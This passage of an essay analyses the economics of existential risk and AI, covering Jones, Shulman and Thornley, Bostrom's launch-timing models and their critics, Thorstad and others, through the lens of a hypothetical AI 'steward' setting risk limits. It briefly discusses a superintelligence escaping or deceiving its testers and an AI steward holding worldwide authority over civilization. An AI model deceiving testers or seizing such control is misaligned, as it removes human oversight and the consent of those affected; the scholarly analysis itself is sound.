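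Jones starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones makes modest assumptions about how much of the danger from AI safety research can remove. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years. Safety research could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP on it would achieve only half of that reduction.

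Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That figure counts only people alive today, and counting one future generation of the same size raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the average was 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the simulations gave zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. A news column in DT Next put actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified.

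A steward could use Jones's model to decide where to stop demanding precautions. If the risk in his main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend on safety would be nothing. Nuclear regulators and Russell would demand precautions at far lower risks than 0.1%. Jones's result, however, depends on safety spending being as ineffective as he assumes. If a cheap test would remove most of a 0.1% risk, the steward should require the test.

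Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a wider set of dangers. They consider events that would kill at least five billion people, and use Ord's estimates to put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster at about 1% per decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose that the United States take precautions including better protective equipment, early detection of new diseases in wastewater, and research on AI safety. They expect these precautions to cost less than $400 billion in total over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

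In a world of fewer than nine billion people, a catastrophe that killed five billion would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the precautions are worth their cost even if future generations don't matter. With less conservative assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

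A steward can use the same prices to work out how much benefit would justify an added risk. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, a one in a million chance of extinction costs $80 billion. The steward would allow an activity with that risk if it was worth more than $80 billion to the world, and an activity worth $1 billion could carry a risk of up to 1 in 80 million. These prices come from studies of small risks to individuals, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. It is reasonable to apply them to a risk as small as one in a million, but the workers and shoppers in those studies were not pricing a risk that everyone would die together.

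Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis is also the right standard for people who care greatly about the distant future. They say an argument based on all future generations "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care, or pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies with only a minute chance of causing disaster. Voters would reject such policies. But if citizens want to protect future generations for moral reasons, governments can include in the analysis what those citizens are willing to pay to do so. If each American paid $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion annually, enough for large refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization.

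Shulman and Thornley argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme one, because the cheapest precautions provide most of the reduction. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying civilization, for a total risk of 1%. A precaution that halves either chance cuts the total by half a percentage point. A second precaution that halves the other chance then cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

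This is a good argument for governments that currently spend very little on reducing risk. It is less helpful for a steward, which would probably take the cheap precautions first and then have to decide what to do about the remaining risk. Cost-benefit analysis and concern for future generations lead to the most different conclusions about that remaining risk. A steward also doesn't need to win elections, so it could impose sacrifices that voters would reject. The other reason for restraint, that people should respect their fellow citizens' preferences, applies even more strongly to a steward.

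### Whether the steward can leave out future generations

Jones's models all give future people some weight, but the one with a one-time risk gives them little. At a combined discount of 2% a year, the entire future counts for as much as 50 undiscounted years. The simpler model, which has an off switch, seems to avoid this problem. Population size and the discount rate cancel out of its formula, so the cut-off is 1.7% a year whether the steward cares about the next 50 years or the next billion.

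They cancel because everyone who lives after the AI is switched off enjoys the higher income. Without the AI, they would all stay at today's standard of living forever. A longer future then increases both what humanity could lose and what it could gain. In reality, a steward that blocks one technology usually delays higher incomes instead of preventing them forever, since people will find other ways to get richer. When growth continues at 2% a year without the AI, the length of the future makes an enormous difference. These cut-offs use the formula from the one-time model with a γ of 2:

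| Weight of the whole future | Growth of 10% instead of 2% | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years, as in Jones's paper | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 175,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 175 million | 1 in 140 million |

The numbers shrink so quickly because ordinary growth eventually brings most of the same benefit. Today's standard of living is already worth six-sevenths of the maximum, and 2% growth closes the remaining gap by about 2% a year. Over all time, the gap adds up to about seven years of the best possible life. Infinite wealth today is therefore worth losing about seven years of the future, which in a billion-year future is equivalent to a 1 in 140 million risk of losing it all. This is close to Bostrom's exchange rate, in which avoiding a one-year delay to a future of that length is worth a 1 in a billion risk.

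With a γ of 1, a longer future raises the cut-off instead. The acceptable risk for 10% growth rises from about 36% towards 80%, because further increases in income keep adding value. But that requires consumption to grow by 10% a year indefinitely. After 10,000 years, people would have to consume more than $10^{400}$ times as much as today, which no physical economy could provide.

Jones himself tested a lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight. The acceptable risk for a singularity fell from 7.1% to 3.1% at a γ of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at a γ of 3. If the AI also halved the death rate, however, the acceptable risk rose to 91% at both values of γ. The birth rate stays the same in this calculation while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever and much of the gain comes from extra people. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births is fixed and nobody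 discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50% to achieve it.

But these calculations compare using the AI now with never using it. If people could get the same longer lives a century later by some safer route, blocking the AI would delay that gain by a century rather than prevent it. A steward that cared about a billion-year future would accept only a tiny risk to avoid that delay. Jones omits the option of waiting from his model, but says that it may be best to delay using an AI until people can make it safer.

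Models that give little weight to future generations are therefore more useful for ruling risks out than for approving them. Suppose a technology would raise growth from 2% to 10%, save no lives and carry a one-time extinction risk of 10%. With a γ of 2, that risk is too high even under Jones's assumptions, so a steward can block the technology without deciding how much future people matter. A 3% risk would be acceptable under those assumptions, but not if the steward gave the whole future more weight than about 130 years of the present.

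## The view that deaths during delay justify accepting risk

Models that give little weight to future generations allow the most risk when a technology also lengthens lives. Bostrom (2026) takes this furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when someone who counts only people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to be launched. He concludes that they should often accept a very large risk. He does not retract his 2003 argument that a tiny cut in existential risk outweighs a long delay.

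### Surgery and Russian roulette

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong because a roulette player who doesn't play is safe. He prefers the case of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day of the operation, but if it succeeds, the patient gains years of better health.

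Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. A superintelligence that shared human goals might cure all diseases, reverse ageing, and protect people from wars and engineered pandemics.

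The paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. It also leaves out what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, theology and the moral status of digital minds.

### Launching now or never

The paper's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is just over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He assumes that with superintelligence, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

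If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97.1\%$$

The cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be $1 - 40/60$, or about 33%. The cut-off is higher if life also gets better. If each year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the cut-off is 98.6% for a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years and 66.7% for one of 60 years.

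These figures refer to the chance that everyone dies. Bostrom thinks an AI with the wrong goals might well leave many people alive, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher. But a failed launch could also be worse than death, as several readers argued in comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One feared that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model includes no outcome worse than death. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as success would be good, the cut-off would drop from 97% to 49%.

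A steward would rarely have to choose between allowing a launch now and blocking it forever, because it could also block the launch until the technology was safer. Bostrom's other models include this option of delay.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Suppose safety research lowers the risk of a launch over time, but some people die before the launch happens. Let $p$ be the current risk of launching and $r$ the rate at which it falls. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one. Bostrom sets $m_0$ to 1/40, or 2.5%, and $m_1$ to 1/1,400.

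During a year of waiting, a fraction $m_0$ of people die. Each of them would have had a $1-p$ chance of another 1,400 years. The risk meanwhile falls by about $rp$, which gives everyone still alive that much more chance of the same 1,400 years. They also live through the year itself. Dividing all of this by 1,400 shows that waiting is worthwhile as long as

$$rp + m_1 > m_0(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

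The steward should therefore launch once the risk has fallen to the level on the right. If the risk starts at $p_0$, that takes

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

years. If the result is negative, the steward should launch at once. For a risk that falls by 10% each year, $r$ is about 0.105 and the launch level is 19%. The formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
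|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The paper's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the error.

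Very slow and very fast safety research both favour an early launch. When research is very slow, people would die waiting for little improvement in safety, and when it is very fast, the work is soon done. Long waits make sense when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. If safety research makes no progress, the steward should launch if the risk is below 97% and never launch if it is above that.

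However, these waits are too short, because the model's death rate is too high for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of humanity. Bostrom uses a yearly rate of 2.5%, three times as high. He gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, which produces the right average lifespan but the wrong timing, since most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, the launch level for a risk that falls by 10% a year drops from 19% to about 6%. The wait from a starting risk of 20% then grows from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less if we account for people aging during the wait.

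### Binder's simpler model

Damon Binder published a simpler timing model in 2021, which Bostrom cites. It covers humanity's survival but leaves out individual deaths. In the model, each year without superintelligence carries some background risk $\lambda$ of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, and a successful launch ends that risk. Waiting adds to this background risk (state risk) but lowers the risk from the launch itself (transition risk).

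If $S(t)$ is the chance that humanity survives until year $t$, its overall chance of a good future is $S(t)\,(1-p(t))$. Waiting reduces the first factor by a proportion $\lambda$ each year and increases the second. The best moment to launch comes when the two rates are equal:

$$\frac{-p'(t)}{1-p(t)} = \lambda$$

The left side is the proportional yearly improvement in the chance that a launch succeeds. For a risk that falls at a steady rate $r$, this means launching when

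$$p = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+r}$$

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, the launch level is about 1%. The formula is almost the same as Bostrom's because $m_1$ is so small. Nearly all of the difference between 1% and 19% comes from replacing the annual chance of human extinction with the annual chance that a particular person dies.

Binder concluded from this that sharing a new safety technique could make things worse. A government that fears being destroyed in a war has a higher background risk than humanity as a whole. If it puts that risk at 1% a year, it should launch once the risk of launching falls to about 9%. The new technique could bring the risk down to a level that tempts such a government but is still too high for everyone else.

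A steward could prevent that by blocking the government's launch. It could also lower the background risk, $\lambda$, by blocking other dangerous activities. If it reduced $\lambda$ to the natural level of roughly 1 in a million a year, then under Binder's formula it should wait until the launch risk was about 1 in 100,000. The formula gives no weight to deaths from old age during that wait.

### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

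At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while a 40-year life is worth 18. The highest acceptable risk for launching now instead of never then falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting at 3% is an ordinary assumption, but it weakens the paper's most striking number, the 97%, more than most of the objections do.

Two further adjustments partly cancel out. If life after the launch is twice as good, people have more to gain and should launch sooner. If extra years are worth less to someone who already has many, they should be more careful. Bostrom models the second effect with the same kind of formula that Jones uses for consumption, but applies it to years of life and sets the risk aversion to 0.26, a typical value from health economics. Here is how each step changes the answer when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

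| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, and life is twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, and extra years are worth less | 8.4 years | 21% |

A risk aversion of 0.26 is still very low. Someone with that value would accept up to a 40% chance of dying at once for a 60% chance of doubling the value of their remaining life. Bostrom himself writes that few people would take such a bet at even odds, and it seems unlikely that many would at 60%.

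A better future strengthens the case for launching early only up to a point, because it also makes reducing the risk more valuable. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate should keep waiting while the risk was above 34% and falling by 10% a year. Discounting can also favor launching earlier, since impatient people want the future sooner when it is much better than the present.

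People differ widely from the average. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year wait, and someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose by taking the risk. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for better odds. Many theories of public policy give extra weight to the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. He notes that although poor countries have younger populations, their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

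The conclusion changes on the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that old people value their lives highly, but they might not value another thousand years in proportion.

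### Fast to the capability, slow to use it

In the models so far, safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. In his main example, the risk falls in stages from that point, at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

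The risk therefore drops by almost half in 1.3 years of waiting. At 5% a year, the rate he assumes before the system exists, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years. If that is right, a pause after the system is built is worth far more than a pause now. If the system is five years away, the best pause after its completion is 9 months if today's risk is 20% and 1.3 years if it is 50%. At either risk level, if people could also choose when to build the system, they should build it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later.

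Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The numbers behind it are assumptions, though. Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when his first and second stages end. The advice also depends on developers keeping a finished superintelligence under control while they study it. If the system could escape or deceive its testers, the danger would begin when developers built it, and building it sooner would bring the danger forward.

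Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers repeatedly run tests that it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to launch soon if it keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a scenario where the system already exists and safety research progresses faster, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly.

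He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may refuse a later one that would have done more good. Research may move to military projects or to less careful countries. Computer hardware may keep improving, so that progress is sudden when the pause ends. A steward with worldwide authority could prevent some of this, but it would worsen two other dangers he lists, that enforcing the pause leads to totalitarian control and that the pause never ends.

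Bostrom explains how a delay might never end. Someone who has resolved to swim in cold water can keep deciding at the edge that now is not the time. He worries most about this when a single actor has broad discretion over the launch date. The level of risk at which his model allows a launch offers some protection, because it doesn't change as the date approaches. A steward that announced in advance that it would allow a launch at 6% risk would have to explain itself if it still refused at 5%.

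### The price of a year's delay

On the person-affecting view, a one-year delay to a technology that would end ageing is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, because about 0.8% of humanity would die during the delay. On the impersonal view, if humanity's future would last a billion years, a cut of one part in a billion is enough, a threshold about eight million times lower.

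In the earlier example, launching a technology carries a 1% risk that halves with every decade of preparation. On the impersonal view, the steward should wait about 194 years. If the technology would end ageing and only existing people count, the steward should launch it today, because the first year of waiting would cut the risk by only 0.07 percentage points.

A steward could also take a position between these views, counting extinction as 100 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive because of the generations that would never exist. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by at least about 0.008 percentage points. In the same example, the steward would wait roughly 30 years.

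Most technologies would not end ageing, so the person-affecting view permits much less risk for them. A drug that saved a million people a year would save 1 in 8,000 of the world's population. If only the number of deaths matters, a one-year ban on the drug would be justified if it removed an extinction risk of more than 1 in 8,000. If most of those patients were old, the threshold would be lower, because extinction would also take many decades from the young. Deaths during delay provide no reason to accept any risk from a technology that saves nobody.

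### Who would consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a complete ban. But he thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk, and he doubts they would get it. He thinks an average person asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%.

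Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the comments on the online version. He objected that in real surgery the patient decides, whereas the paper seems to leave the decision to a planner who adds up years of life. Bostrom replied that working out the harms and benefits can help a patient choose, and that his analysis doesn't depend on who makes the final decision. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it would not justify a steward using the model to approve a launch, because the steward would be deciding for eight billion people.

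Kulveit also argued that people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that carries on after them. Bostrom replied that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one so that their grandparents survive. These wishes could roughly balance out among people already alive. The wish for humanity to continue is not offset in this way, and Bostrom conceded that it belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

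People disagree about how strong that wish is. One commenter pointed to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as evidence that most people care mainly about those now living. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to treating AI differently from medicine, housing or war because of its link to extinction, a treatment it traces to Bostrom's 2003 essay. But even a modest concern for later generations makes a large difference. The commenter who found the error in the table calculated that if the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, people who gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

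Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked what the argument would have implied for earlier generations. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had been offered a potion with a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 90% chance of killing everyone. By the simple model they should have drunk it, since 140 expected years are better than 40. If they had, probably nobody alive today would have been born. A defender can answer that no such potion existed. The example still shows that the model leaves a lot out, because most of us are glad that our ancestors did not get that choice and make it by that rule.

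### Who would gain

The 97% figure drew an especially sharp objection from one reader. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of people who die at launch. The reader imagined killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find this monstrous, yet the simple model rates it as highly as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. For anyone who cares about the future, killing 97% for certain is even the better option, since the survivors could have descendants.

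Bostrom replied that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Under its assumptions, the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and he added the later models because this one leaves out so much. He also thought that actively killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing a technology is not, even if the expected deaths were equal. In the paper, he warns that its analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

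Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause," which lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while others act on them. This seems too harsh, since philosophers often work out the implications of views they don't fully share, and Bostrom said in the comments that he does not endorse this view as the whole truth. But in his conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating the restriction, and a company that wanted to launch early could easily quote that.

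The reader's example also shows that the models assume everyone alive gets the longer life, which is a problem even if nobody is killed deliberately. If only 1% of people received the treatment, a launch would raise average life expectancy from 40 to about 54 years, and a risk of up to 25% would be acceptable under the simple model. The other 99% would face that risk and gain nothing. A steward that relied on this argument would have to ensure the treatment reached nearly everybody, or accept much less risk.

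The steward could also look for other ways to save the same lives. Some commenters suggested preserving the brains of people who die, so that later technology might revive them. Bostrom thought existing methods might work, but that very few people would use them. He was more hopeful about medicine that slows ageing. If such medicine cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year before the launch, the best pause in his five-year scenario would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50%, and from 2.2 to 7.4 years for one of 80%. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the pause for the 80% risk would last 22 years. A steward that approved safe research on ageing first would therefore have less reason to accept a dangerous launch.

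## Whether risk will fall and whether waiting lowers it

Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed assumes that humanity could last a billion years. That is realistic only if the risk per century falls far below today's level and stays there. Ord's risk budget depends on the same decline. The models of when to launch superintelligence also assume that waiting makes a launch safer. If these assumptions are wrong, a steward could restrict people for centuries and protect very little.

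### What a century's risk is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out the value of reducing existential risk if it never falls by itself. He starts from a simple model that, according to his earlier paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), comes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

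$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a steward removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk but can't change the risk in later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If it survives, it gets this century and the whole future after it, which together are worth

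$$v + \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = \frac{v}{r}$$

The gain is $fr \times v/r$, which simplifies to $fv$. The level of risk cancels out because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether that risk is 20% or 2%, and removing it completely is worth one century.

At Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 a century, $v/r$ is six centuries, so cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only six years. Bostrom would accept a delay of over 10 million years for the same cut. The smallest cut that justifies a one-year delay rises from Bostrom's 1 in a billion to about 1 in 600. Oddly, a steward that expected the danger to stay high should restrict people much less than one that expected a safe future.

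Even if later centuries are better than this one, the case for sacrifice still fails when risk is high. Suppose the tenth century, counting from this one, is worth ten times the present one, the twentieth is worth twenty times, and so on. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is then worth half a present century, while removing a tenth of a 0.2% risk is worth 50.

The value of blocking one technology also depends on the other dangers that remain. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) re-examines a proposal to spend $250 billion on cutting biological risk by 1%. One of the original estimates put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming humanity otherwise lasts a million years. If total existential risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because something else would probably destroy most of the future the programme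 saved. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

A steward might do better than any single programme, since it could reduce many risks at once and keep them low. If it removed a fraction *f* of the risk in every century, the gain would be

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{v}{r}$$

If existential risk is 20% a century, permanently cutting it by 10%, to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century. A 90% cut is worth 45 centuries, and a 99.9% cut is worth almost 5,000. Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could change the risk so far ahead. A steward that stayed in power might be able to, but it would have to keep its restrictions in place for as long as the future they protected.

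### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. It restores the case for sacrifice because people who get through the dangerous period have a long future ahead of them. Let *N* be the number of dangerous centuries, including this one, and $V_{\text{safe}}$ the value of the future after them. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth

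$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{safe}}$$

The first term is always less than one century's value. The second multiplies the rise in this century's chance of survival by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of a 20% risk, measured in present centuries:

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
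|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

So the hypothesis helps only if the dangerous period is short and the time after it is very safe. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

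Under the formula, shortening the dangerous period also makes survival more likely. If existential risk is 20% a century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten dangerous centuries and a 64% chance of surviving two. If progress ends the danger, a steward that slowed everything down could therefore make survival less likely.

### Wisdom and distance

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a person does, by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains how greater wisdom or maturity would reduce the risk enough. A fall from 20% a century to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. If a government that answers for 5% of the world's people came to answer for everyone, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. More patient institutions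 might help too, but voters could reject a government much more patient than they are. Several virtues together might be enough, though nobody has made that argument in detail.

Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Thorstad doubts it would soon protect them from engineered diseases or hostile AI, which make up much more of the risk in estimates like Ord's.

He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage its risks. An AI steward would be such an entity, and if it worked, it could cause the fall in risk that his objections call into doubt. But its makers can't assume this when they choose its risk limit, because the danger could return if the steward failed or people retired it.

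### How growth could buy safety

Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, later developed with Philip Trammell, to be among the best for the time of perils hypothesis. In their simplest version, each level of technology carries its own annual risk, and society can't skip levels. Moving twice as fast halves the time spent at each level and so halves the risk from it. Faster growth can therefore lower cumulative risk even if it raises next year's risk by bringing a more dangerous level sooner.

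This requires later technology to be safer than today's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how that could happen even if every invention adds danger. At technology level *A*, people could consume an amount *A*, but they keep only a share *x* of it and give up the rest for safety. The annual risk is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ sets the overall scale, *α* how strongly technology raises risk, and *β* how strongly sacrifice lowers it. A poor society gives up nothing, so its risk rises with technology. As in Jones's models, people value safety more as they get richer, and eventually they give up enough for the risk to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed a similar one for pollution.

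In the researchers' simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, risk aversion is 1.5 and the annual risk today is about 0.1%. The risk peaks roughly 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a human-caused existential catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

People in the model sacrifice a great deal. With these settings, the share of potential consumption that they keep eventually falls by 1.2% a year, or about 70% over a century. Consumption still grows, but at 0.8% a year instead of 2%, and the risk falls by only 0.4% a year. If technology grew more slowly, in proportion to the fourth power of time, it would still improve forever, but the risk would fall so slowly that a catastrophe would be certain.

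### When growth doesn't help

In this model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if risk aversion is above 1. At exactly 1, the risk approaches zero too slowly, and below 1 it levels off above zero. Safety spending must also be able to outpace the danger, which requires *β* to be greater than *α*. Otherwise, people could avoid catastrophe only by cutting consumption to nothing. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

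Speeding up all technology also differs from speeding up only its dangerous parts. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and accelerating all other technology reduces humanity's chance of long-term survival from above zero to zero.

The argument is weaker for transition risks. In an online discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn, a few of which are deadly. Drawing faster brings the deadly ball sooner but doesn't change the chance that there is one. Going faster does increase the risk if running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that transition risk can make the safest rate of growth finite, so society can also go too fast. The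 business newsletter 2PM (2026) quotes this passage but takes the paper as a case against slowing down.

Thorstad made two main objections to the early model. It treated consumption as the source of danger, although most of the risk comes from technology, and it assumed that society spends the right amount on safety. The newer formula addresses the first objection because technology itself raises the risk in it. It doesn't fully address a related worry that safety research can be dangerous. For example, people could use a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth to send one towards it.

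The objection about spending remains strong. Every country benefits when another pays to prevent extinction, so each has a reason to pay too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. A steward could remove much of the underspending by making every country contribute. But if it held back growth in general, people would have less wealth to spend on safety. Blocking only the riskiest technologies would avoid most of that loss, and the researchers stress that their paper is not an argument against regulating such technologies.

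### Whether faster science is worth the danger

Matt Clancy of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated what a year of scientific progress is worth if it also brings engineered pandemics closer. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), he imagines a parent who can delay science by one year, which also delays the start of a dangerous period and spares the child a year of danger. If the child died in that year, the grandchild would never be born, so two lives' worth of welfare would be lost. A yearly risk of death *d* is therefore an expected loss of 2*d* lives' worth of welfare.

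The grandchild loses something from the delay, however. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises lifetime welfare by 0.125% through higher income and by 0.261% through longer life. The two sides balance when

$$2d = 0.125\% + 0.261\%, \quad \text{so} \quad d \approx 0.2\%$$

In Clancy's fuller models, the break-even risk is 0.13% to 0.15% a year. He compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were subject experts. Both groups expected far fewer deaths than the break-even level, so he concludes that faster science is worthwhile if the danger would not end civilization.

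The risk of extinction changes the answer:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added risk of extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

The last row measures the future's value in years of the world's present welfare. Clancy prefers the superforecasters' figures and generally favours faster science. But someone who takes the impersonal view and expects humanity to last a million years should prefer the pause even with those figures, if a year's pause means one less year of danger.

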